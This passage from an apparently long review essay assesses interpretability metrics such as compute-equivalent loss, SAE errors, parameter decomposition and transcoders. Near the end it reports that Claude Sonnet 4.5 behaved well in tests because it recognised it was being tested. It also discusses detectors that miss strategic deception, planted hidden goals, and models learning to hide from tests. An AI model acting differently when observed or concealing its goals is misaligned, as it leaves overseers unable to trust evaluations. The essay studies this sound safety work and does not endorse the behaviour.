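Checkpoints are practical because they share the original model's architecture, tokenizer and training data, and using them requires no further training. The final checkpoint is the original model, so a score of 100% means matching the original model's performance.

The problem is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually start with a high rate and lower it gradually, often along a cosine curve. A high rate makes fast progress but keeps the weights from settling, so lowering it reduces the loss further. A checkpoint from the middle of training hasn't had the full benefit of this, so Hoffmann and colleagues warn that its loss is higher than that of a model whose schedule was planned to end at that point. They found that performance clearly suffered when the schedule was more than 25% longer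 than the training run.

Comparing the altered model with checkpoints from the original training run makes replacements look better than they are. Suppose a checkpoint at 8% of training has the same loss as the altered model. A separate model trained with a full learning-rate schedule over that 8% would have a lower loss, so matching the altered model would take less than 8% of the training compute.

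The bias is largest for the most damaging replacements, because these correspond to the earliest checkpoints. Researchers could remove it by training several short runs, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, or reduce it by briefly training a few checkpoints further while lowering the learning rate.

### The decomposition of a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, then decomposed its weights with a successor to Stochastic Parameter Decomposition.

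The method writes each of the model's 24 weight matrices as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder. A second network uses the model's activations to give each subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 for each token. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask, a number between that subcomponent's importance and 1. It chooses some masks at random and others to do as much damage as possible. If the output still changes little, the subcomponents with low importance were unnecessary for that token. The finished decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, with an average of 205 active at each token.

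Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss with different masks and looked up each loss on the model's training curve. They call the resulting measure "pretraining compute recovered". All the decomposed versions below leave out the remainder. The last column scores the same losses against a uniform predictor, which has a loss of 10.83 on this model's vocabulary.

| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered | Score against a uniform predictor |
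|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All subcomponents fully active | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% | 97.2% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% | 97.0% |
| Each mask equal to the importance | 2.99 | 9.4% | 96.5% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 96.2% |

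The 82.4% was measured with every subcomponent active, so it only measures how closely the subcomponents add up to the original weights, not how well a small number of them explains the model. Their sum is very close to the original weights, but the remaining difference still lowers performance as much as cutting training compute by 18%.

The random masks are also a lenient test, since they leave an unnecessary subcomponent at half strength on average. The 11.8% figure is the best measure of the explanation itself, because it comes from running only the subcomponents that the method identifies as relevant to each token.

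None of these rows uses masks chosen to do damage. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats, and after 160 steps it was 25. KL divergence isn't the same as a rise in loss, so these figures can't be converted directly into training compute, but they suggest that under the worst masks the model would perform only as well as one trained with very little compute. The researchers don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every such attack.

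### Comparing the decomposition with other methods

Bushnaq and colleagues knew of only one other published figure, the 10% for GPT-4. They note that their own method recovers 8% to 27% while decomposing the whole model, whereas the GPT-4 SAE replaced the activations at a single layer. They add that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

That assumption is doubtful. The small model was trained on 52 billion tokens, or about 780 tokens per parameter, while the most efficient ratio under the re-estimated scaling law is around 20. According to that law, a model with 230 million parameters could reach the same loss with 36% of the compute. If Bushnaq and colleagues had measured their model against the most efficient models instead of its own checkpoints, even the unaltered network would have scored 36%.

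Training on so much text also changes how much compute a given rise in loss represents, because the loss falls so slowly late in a long run that a small rise is equivalent to losing a large share of the training compute. For a rise of 0.31 nats, the law gives a compute fraction of 27% if the model's size can change with the budget and 11% if its size is fixed. The 11% is much closer to the 8.0% in the table.

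Learning-rate decay biases the estimate in the opposite direction. The small model's learning rate fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, and at 8% of training it was still about 99% of the peak. If a complete schedule would have lowered the loss at that point by 0.05 nats, the 8.0% estimate should be about 6.5%.

The same rise in loss also cancels out more of a better model's training compute. A rise of 0.31 nats is equivalent to training the small model with 8% of its compute, but by the published Chinchilla constants, it would be equivalent to training a model whose loss is 2 with only 1% of its compute. The decomposition might therefore score far below 10% if it raised the loss of a model like GPT-4 by the same amount.

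The paper also compares the decomposition with transcoders. It reports those results as raw increases in loss, but the transcoders ran in the same 67-million-parameter model, so the table above can be used to convert them roughly to training compute.

The researchers trained transcoders in the usual way, to imitate each layer's output, and replaced all four MLP layers with them. The decomposition did less damage than these transcoders with the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting the parts. The comparison was arguably unfair, because only the decomposition had trained on the model's final predictions. Once the transcoders also trained on the final predictions, the best of them did better than the decomposition. One of these transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23 nats, to 2.94, which corresponds to 12% of the training compute. The decomposition raised it by 0.42 nats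 in the same test, which corresponds to less than 8%. The decomposition raised the loss by less in the whole-model table, so the two sets of tests aren't strictly comparable.

The transcoders did well only when tested the way they were trained. Some were trained with each transcoder receiving the original model's activations. When they received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5 nats. The decomposition's loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 nats in every version of the test. A single compute figure for the transcoders would have hidden their dependence on how they were tested.

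The number of replaced layers also matters. In these experiments, inserting one separately trained transcoder raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 nats, while inserting all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99 nats. An increase of 0.13 nats is equivalent to training with about 27% of the compute, and an increase of 0.56 nats to training with well under 8%. Tracing circuits through SAE features requires SAEs at many layers at once, so a figure for one SAE, such as the 10% for GPT-4, is likely to be optimistic for that purpose.

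Few papers yet report lost performance in terms of training compute. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) extends parameter decomposition to much larger models, including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B. Its main experiments decompose one weight matrix per model and test whether the parts are interpretable, distinct from each other and useful for editing the model. They don't test how much of the model's performance the decomposition preserves.

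### Cost and precision

Conmy objected to compute-equivalent loss mainly because calculating it requires information about smaller models, while loss recovered requires only an SAE and its model. Gao replied that smaller models take little compute compared with the original and that many model series already include them.

Gao's reply is convincing for companies that train large models, since they usually train smaller ones first, but less so for others. To confirm that a model with an SAE inserted performs only as well as one trained with 10% of the compute, outside researchers need a comparable model trained with about that much. A tenth of a large model's training budget is still far more than most interpretability teams can afford, and they may not have the training data either. They can use the measure mainly on models such as Pythia, whose developers released several sizes and many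 checkpoints.

Nanda liked the idea but said that it was "a pain to get the scaling laws precise enough". *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) later supported this concern. It found that the Chinchilla formula poorly predicted the losses of larger models from those of smaller ones, and that the predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data holds up well when the analysis changes. This supports a different use of the scaling law from calculating the compute fraction, which depends heavily on the irreducible loss. The rule doesn't depend on the irreducible loss, because adding a constant to every loss leaves the best model size unchanged.

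Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty because they rarely need to predict the loss of a larger model. A replacement almost always makes a model worse, so the equivalent compute is almost always below the original's, where researchers can measure the loss of smaller models directly. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the lowest achievable loss doesn't follow an exact power law, so fits to small models and to large ones give different projections. Using models close to the relevant range reduces this problem too.

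Estimates of training compute also depend on which parameters are counted. Only about 28 million of the 67 million parameters in Bushnaq and colleagues' model lie outside the embedding, so including the embedding would more than double the total. Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters. The choice makes no difference when comparing a model with its own checkpoints, because it affects every checkpoint equally, but it can change a comparison between models of different sizes.

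The remaining uncertainty is acceptable for some purposes. Because the constants are disputed, we can't tell whether an SAE leaves the equivalent of 9% or 16% of a strong model's training compute. Either way, most of it is lost, which a score of 98% or 99% doesn't indicate.

### Comparisons between sites

Converting losses into compute doesn't reorder SAEs at the same site, because the compute fraction always falls as the loss rises.

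Comparing sites requires the rescaling that Conmy suggested. For example, the SAE at the MLP output of layer 13 in Gemma-7B scored 47% against zero ablation. By the re-estimated constants, the model keeps 83.4% of its training compute with this SAE. That figure alone would make the SAE look better than it is, because the model keeps 71.2% even without that layer's MLP.

Setting the model without the MLP at 0% gives the SAE a score of

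1 − (100 − 83.4)/(100 − 71.2) = 42%.

This is close to the original 47% because, for small rises in loss, the compute lost is almost proportional to the rise, so dividing one compute loss by another gives nearly the same figure as loss recovered. The rescaled figure also depends on whether researchers replace the layer's output with zeros, its mean or the best constant. Compute-equivalent loss avoids this choice of baseline only when researchers use it to measure how much worse the whole model has become.

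## Whether lost performance measures missing understanding

All the scores so far, including compute-equivalent loss, measure how much worse a network performs with an explanation in place of the original part. But researchers usually want to know how much of the mechanism they still can't explain. An explanation can preserve performance perfectly without making anything clearer, or lower performance for reasons that have little to do with what it leaves out.

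### Perfect scores that explain nothing

An SAE can reconstruct every activation exactly if it doesn't have to be sparse. The residual stream of GPT-2 small is a vector of 768 numbers. Suppose an SAE has two entries for each number, one that is active when the number is positive and one that is active when it is negative:

f(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x))

x̂ = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

This SAE scores 100% against any baseline, but it only copies the network's own coordinates, which researchers already found hard to interpret. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford critique, argues that SAEs lose information because they are trained to be sparse, and that without that goal a faithful reconstruction is "basically within reach".

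Sparsity doesn't guarantee an explanation either. Suppose that all activations have length 1, and let s be the largest dot product between any two different ones. Build an SAE with one entry for every activation xᵢ:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(xᵢ · x − s).

The dot product of xᵢ with itself is 1, so on the activation xᵢ only entry i is active, with a value of 1 − s. If that entry's decoder vector is xᵢ/(1 − s), the reconstruction is exact. The SAE scores perfectly with one active entry per token, and with infinitely many entries it would work on any text. But it only lists the activations and doesn't explain what any of them have in common.

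The table compares these two constructions with an ordinary SAE of 24,576 entries, assuming 50 are active at a time. The list covers 2 million tokens of text.

| Dictionary for GPT-2 small | Entries | Active per token | Bits to specify which are active | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own coordinates | 1,536 | 768 | 768 | 100% |
| Ordinary SAE | 24,576 | 50 | 515 | Below 100% |
| List of activations | 2,000,000 | 1 | 21 | 100% |

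The list scores best on both sparsity and bits per token, but its dictionary contains 1.5 billion numbers, about 12 times as many as the model has weights. A measure of simplicity therefore has to count the dictionary as well as the active entries.

Circuits have the same problem, because the whole model is a perfectly faithful circuit for any of its behaviors. Studies such as *MIB* therefore measure faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes.

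A small dictionary could still be incomprehensible. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of the OpenAI team that built the weight-sparse transformers, describes a test that includes comprehension in the score. Researchers describe when each feature is active, predict the activations from the descriptions alone, and run the model on those predictions. The list of activations would fail on new text because none of its descriptions would apply. The network's own coordinates would fail unless someone could accurately describe what makes each one rise and fall.

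Two SAEs can also reconstruct activations equally well but learn different features. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compared the features of SAEs trained from different random starting points. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic, the reconstruction loss stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, when the features of different SAEs were no more alike than those of random dictionaries. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* likewise found that reconstruction could appear finished while the similarity was within 1.5% of the random level.

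SAE features are not always arbitrary. Marks, Mueller and Bau's SAEs for Pythia-70M agreed closely across training runs. But we can't tell from the loss whether an SAE has trained long enough for its features to be reproducible. Researchers who stopped training when the reconstruction stopped improving would have a good score but a dictionary that another run would not reproduce.

### Errors that do more damage than their size suggests

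In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors change a model's predictions as much as random errors of the same size. The test used SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small and ran on 2 million tokens of text. Gurnee replaced an activation x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂, then with a random point at the same distance ε = ‖x − x̂‖ from x, and compared the effects on the model's predictions.

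Measured by KL divergence, the SAE's reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, and the pattern was similar for the loss. For SAEs at the attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. An SAE that scores 90% would score 95% if its errors did half as much damage, and 98% if the damage were divided by 4.5. Part of the loss gap therefore depends on the direction of the errors rather than their size.

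Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations for why SAE errors damage predictions more than random errors do. Shortening an activation without changing its direction had almost no effect, so the damage does not come from SAEs' tendency to produce vectors that are too short. Nor does the difference depend on errors accumulating because an SAE makes related errors at neighbouring tokens. When Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token, the SAE did more than twice as much damage to the prediction there as a random error did.

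The geometry of the activations suggests another cause. For a small error e, the KL divergence is approximately

½ eᵀFe,

where F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. A random error of length ε in D dimensions has an average effect of ½ε² × tr(F)/D, where tr(F) is the sum of the sensitivities. Suppose the model uses only d of the D dimensions, is equally sensitive to all of those, and ignores the rest. A random error then wastes most of its length on dimensions that don't matter. An SAE error that lies entirely within the used dimensions does D/d times as much damage. Ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would mean that the model uses between 45% and 22% of the dimensions.

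Gurnee raised this possibility, and *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) tested it with random errors that follow the directions in which real activations vary. The study first reproduced the original result with ordinary random errors. At layer 6, the new errors did about as much damage as the SAE's errors. The match varied a good deal between layers, but the new errors were generally closer to the SAE's in damage than ordinary random errors were. Most of the apparent abnormality seems to come from comparing the SAE's errors with ordinary random errors, which are an unsuitable baseline.

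Some of the damage could still come from missing features. Gurnee pointed out that GPT-2 small represents a token's position with about 20 dimensions, so an SAE would need about 20 active features to represent position alone. The sparsity penalty discourages activating that many, so an SAE may leave some out, and the extra damage would then reflect information that the SAE failed to capture.

The experiment also counts against a common alternative to the loss, the fraction of variance explained. That measure depends only on the size of the errors, so it would give the SAE's reconstruction and Gurnee's random points the same score.

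*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* gives further evidence that the errors are systematic. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. The passages that larger SAEs reconstructed poorly were mostly the same ones that smaller SAEs did. The paper proposes that SAEs introduce some errors as well as leaving features out. Errors introduced by the SAE would raise the loss without reflecting any part of the mechanism that researchers had missed.

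### Closing the gap without new features

If much of the error is systematic, a small correction should remove much of it. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) briefly trained finished SAEs further, using the model's predictions as well as the reconstruction error. It compared adjusting all of an SAE's weights with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction:

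W + BA.

If W has m rows and n columns, B is an m × r matrix and A is an r × n matrix, where r is the rank of the correction. For a matrix of 16,000 rows and 2,000 columns, a rank-2 correction has 36,000 adjustable numbers instead of 32 million. Adjusting everything worked best, but a rank-2 correction achieved more than half of that improvement. The study concludes that a substantial part of the error comes from a relatively simple problem that is easy to correct.

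A correction this small can hardly add thousands of missing features. It is more like the two fitted numbers that a Redwood researcher proposed to correct the parenthesis checker's overconfidence. Researchers who make such a correction get a better score but learn hardly anything new about the network.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies LoRA to the language model around an SAE, training the model to work with the SAE's reconstructions in place of its usual activations. This closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap without changing the SAE's features.

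The effect is larger when measured in training compute. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, and an SAE reduces its performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute, the figure for GPT-4. By the published Chinchilla constants, closing 30% of the loss gap without finding any new features would raise this to about 18%, and closing 55% would raise it to about 32%.

One interpretation is that the adaptation corrects a flaw in the test. The original layers never received SAE reconstructions in training, so they may handle them badly even when the necessary information is present. This resembles spoofing, in which an ablation lowers performance by supplying a misleading value. Adaptation can't restore information that the SAE has discarded, so any improvement must come from better use of what remains.

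The other interpretation is that adaptation changes the model researchers wanted to explain, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Adapted layers might learn to reconstruct a missing feature from the others. If an SAE lost the feature for "this text is in French" but kept features for individual French words, later layers could learn to detect the language from those words. Performance would recover, but the original model would not have worked that way, and researchers would still have no account of the missing feature. Li and Janson had a similar reason for not training models with dropout before ablating them.

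Training might also improve the model in ways unrelated to the SAE. Researchers can check for this by giving the original model the same adaptation without an SAE. If L′ is the loss after adaptation, the fair comparison is

L′(with SAE) − L′(without SAE).

Even this difference measures how much useful information the SAE discards, not how well it describes what the original layers do with the information.

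The purpose of the explanation affects which interpretation matters. A company could deploy the adapted model with its SAE in place, and the SAE's features would then carry all the information passing through that layer. A researcher investigating why the original model misbehaved can't substitute a different model, so the unadapted loss is more relevant, even though it includes some damage that a simple correction would remove.

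### When leaving something out costs nothing

Errors in the replacement make the loss gap overstate how much understanding is missing. The gap can also be too small, because two redundant circuits can mask each other's effect on the loss and some parts of a network may have no useful function.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study parts of this kind in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share space, which can create connections between unrelated features. These connections, called interference weights, are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, rewrote its weights as direct connections between interpretable parts, and measured how strongly each connection affects the output and whether the effect helps.

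Leaving out an irrelevant connection doesn't change the loss, and leaving out a harmful one lowers it. A researcher who wants to know what the network learned to do may be able to ignore both. The loss was a good guide for that purpose in an earlier toy model, where a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit the model had been trained to implement. But a researcher who wants to predict the network's mistakes needs the harmful connections. An explanation without them would predict the network's behavior less accurately, even though its loss would be lower.

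### Testing what the altered model can do

An average loss combines thousands of kinds of prediction, so two models with the same loss can differ in what they can do, especially if the important differences lie in a few predictions. Even on a single token, the same rise in loss can have different consequences. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and an SAE raises the loss by 0.3 nats. If the right answer had a probability of 90%, its probability falls to 67% and the model still chooses it. If the probability was 55%, it falls to 41% and the model chooses the wrong answer.

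Anders and Bloom (2024) tested GPT-2 small on 1,000 questions from LAMBADA, which asks a model to supply the last word of a passage. The unaltered model answered 26.6% correctly. They then replaced the residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction, one layer at a time. This lowered accuracy appreciably in late layers but only slightly in early ones.

The loss on web text would have predicted this general trend but not every detail. On web text, the damage increased with each layer up to layer 10, then fell slightly at layer 11. But on LAMBADA, accuracy was lower with the layer-11 SAE than with the layer-10 one, although the two gave about the same loss on the LAMBADA passages.

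Anders and Bloom also divided the questions into four groups, according to whether the original and altered models answered correctly. The rise in loss had roughly the same distribution in all four, so it did little to show whether the SAE had ruined an answer, corrected one or made no difference. This is probably because they averaged the loss over the whole passage. If the loss on the answer rises by 3 nats in a 75-token passage and nothing else changes, the average rises by only 0.04 nats.

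In some cases the SAE lowered the probability of the right answer, but the model's answer still changed from wrong to right because the SAE lowered the probability of the competing answers even more. Loss would get worse in these cases even though accuracy improved.

A loss score also applies only to text similar to the text it was measured on. The SAEs in this experiment were trained on passages of 128 tokens. On longer passages from the same source, they used more features, reconstructed the activations less accurately and raised the loss more, particularly in early layers, though one commenter found it encouraging that the loss stayed fairly low up to about 200 tokens. Testing only on short passages would not have shown this deterioration. Gao and colleagues measured GPT-4's SAE on passages of 64 tokens, so neither the 98.2% nor the 10% figure shows how it performs on long documents.

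*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* used three standard benchmarks to test models with SAEs inserted. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The adaptation that reduced the loss gap also improved the models' performance on these benchmarks overall. This suggests that loss and ability usually change together when researchers repair the same SAE in the same model.

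Like scores on other narrow tasks, benchmark scores still need a trivial baseline such as guessing. An average over subjects can also hide a failure, since a small overall drop might come entirely from a larger drop in mathematics.

The most direct check of whether loss reflects ability would compare the altered model with an ordinary model that has the same loss. If a damaged GPT-4 had the same loss as an undamaged model trained with 10% of its compute but answered many more exam questions correctly, the compute figure would exaggerate the lost ability. If it answered fewer, the figure would understate it.

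### Judging explanations by their use

Some researchers conclude that no performance score can show whether an explanation is good enough, and that explanations should be judged by what people can do with them. Buck Shlegeris reached a version of this view a few months after Redwood's experiments with causal scrubbing. He had believed he knew what "loss explained" meant, and later considered this a substantial mistake. The experiments had produced figures such as 20% and 50%, and he couldn't tell whether the explanations were basically wrong or mostly right but missing some minor factors.

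He thought it plausible that existing explanations were good enough for practical work on AI safety, but also plausible that they were so incomplete as to be basically useless. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but he had no argument connecting any particular score to what an explanation could be used for.

Shlegeris suggested that researchers keep using the scores while searching for an explanation, but judge the result by separate tests. These could check whether the explanation helps someone construct inputs that make the model fail, or tell which of two mechanisms the model is using. He argued that language-model developers already work this way, since they train models to lower the loss on web text but judge them largely by how well the models write and answer questions.

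Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Their team included Conmy and Rajamanoharan, who had used loss recovered to compare gated SAEs with standard ones. The team says that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, they learned little about whether SAEs were useful. They had improved the trade-off between sparsity and approximation error, but didn't know how to interpret the result. Perfect reconstruction would have been fantastic, but it seemed highly unrealistic, and they couldn't say what a lower but nonzero error would let anyone do. Nanda called the measures "pretty mediocre metrics" in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

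The team learned more when it tested SAEs on practical tasks. It had expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model, but they did well at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has information about. Nanda summarised the pattern by saying that SAEs help when researchers need hypotheses but lose to simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want, a difference that loss scores do not measure.

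Their main example of a useful result doesn't explain the whole model. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's tests, because it recognised that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic calculated the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this vector from the activations while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this simple method.

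Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but that it now prioritizes work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons are mostly urgent needs, as newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and investigators need to find out what an AI system was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

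### What chosen tasks leave out

An explanation's usefulness on a task shows that it contains something valuable, but doesn't show what it omits. Suppose a model has 100 mechanisms, an explanation covers 90 of them, and researchers randomly choose five tasks that each depend on a different mechanism. The explanation will succeed on all five about 58% of the time. In practice, instead of choosing at random, researchers test behaviours they already know about and can measure, which might not include the behaviour a dangerous mechanism produces.

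The Sonnet 4.5 experiment has this limitation. It succeeded at its task, but that doesn't show how much awareness of testing remained after the vector was subtracted. Nanda and colleagues say that the subtraction only partly solved the problem. If the model could still recognise some tests in another way, its true rate of misaligned behaviour might be higher than 8%.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the pragmatic approach, warns that the more researchers optimise for a stand-in task, the further it tends to drift from the real goal. Nanda and colleagues give the same warning, using the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie. This detector could get an excellent benchmark score and miss strategic deception entirely. They recommend testing on different data and regularly asking how the task might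 differ from the goal.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues for keeping complete understanding as the aim and measuring progress towards it. The essay compares narrow methods to finding a software fault by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead. It compares full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. It also argues that researchers who know why a method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on a new kind of model.

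The essay proposes using causal scrubbing or a successor, along with the test that runs a model on activations predicted from written descriptions. It concedes that the strongest such tests give every existing method a score of exactly zero. Researchers therefore have to use weaker tests and gradually make them stricter. This creates a bad incentive, because a circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an earlier circuit that passed an easier one.

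When every method scores zero, nobody can use the scores to choose between them, which supports Nanda's complaint. But a prospective user can still learn from the scores that no current method comes close to a complete explanation. Success at finding an unexpected feature or changing one behaviour could easily give the opposite impression.

An average loss is a weak form of this check because it hardly changes when the explanation omits a mechanism that matters on only a few tokens. To detect such a mechanism, researchers would have to look at the largest changes in individual predictions, or search for inputs on which the explanation's predictions differ from the model's. They can do this without deciding in advance which behaviour the mechanism controls, as long as they can run the explanation in place of the model.

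Some tasks can reveal what investigators have missed because the researchers who set them know the answer in advance. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group trained a model to have a hidden goal and other groups, who didn't know the goal, practised looking for it. This exercise tests understanding more directly than the loss does, but it covers only planted goals, which may be easier to find than goals that arise in ordinary training.

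Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether the larger aim is achievable. One argued that AI systems contain too much detail for anyone to hold in mind, and that even an answer to a single question is incomplete without an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. This commenter had once hoped for approximate arguments of that kind but had become less optimistic, partly because of self-repair. Another thought ambitious work was worth continuing because a model under pressure to pass a narrow test may learn to hide whatever the test detects.

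A mathematician asked whether researchers might find a good explanation for each small region of the data but no single explanation that covers all of it. If so, they would need to report the loss gap for each region and the share of ordinary text outside all the regions, instead of one global score.
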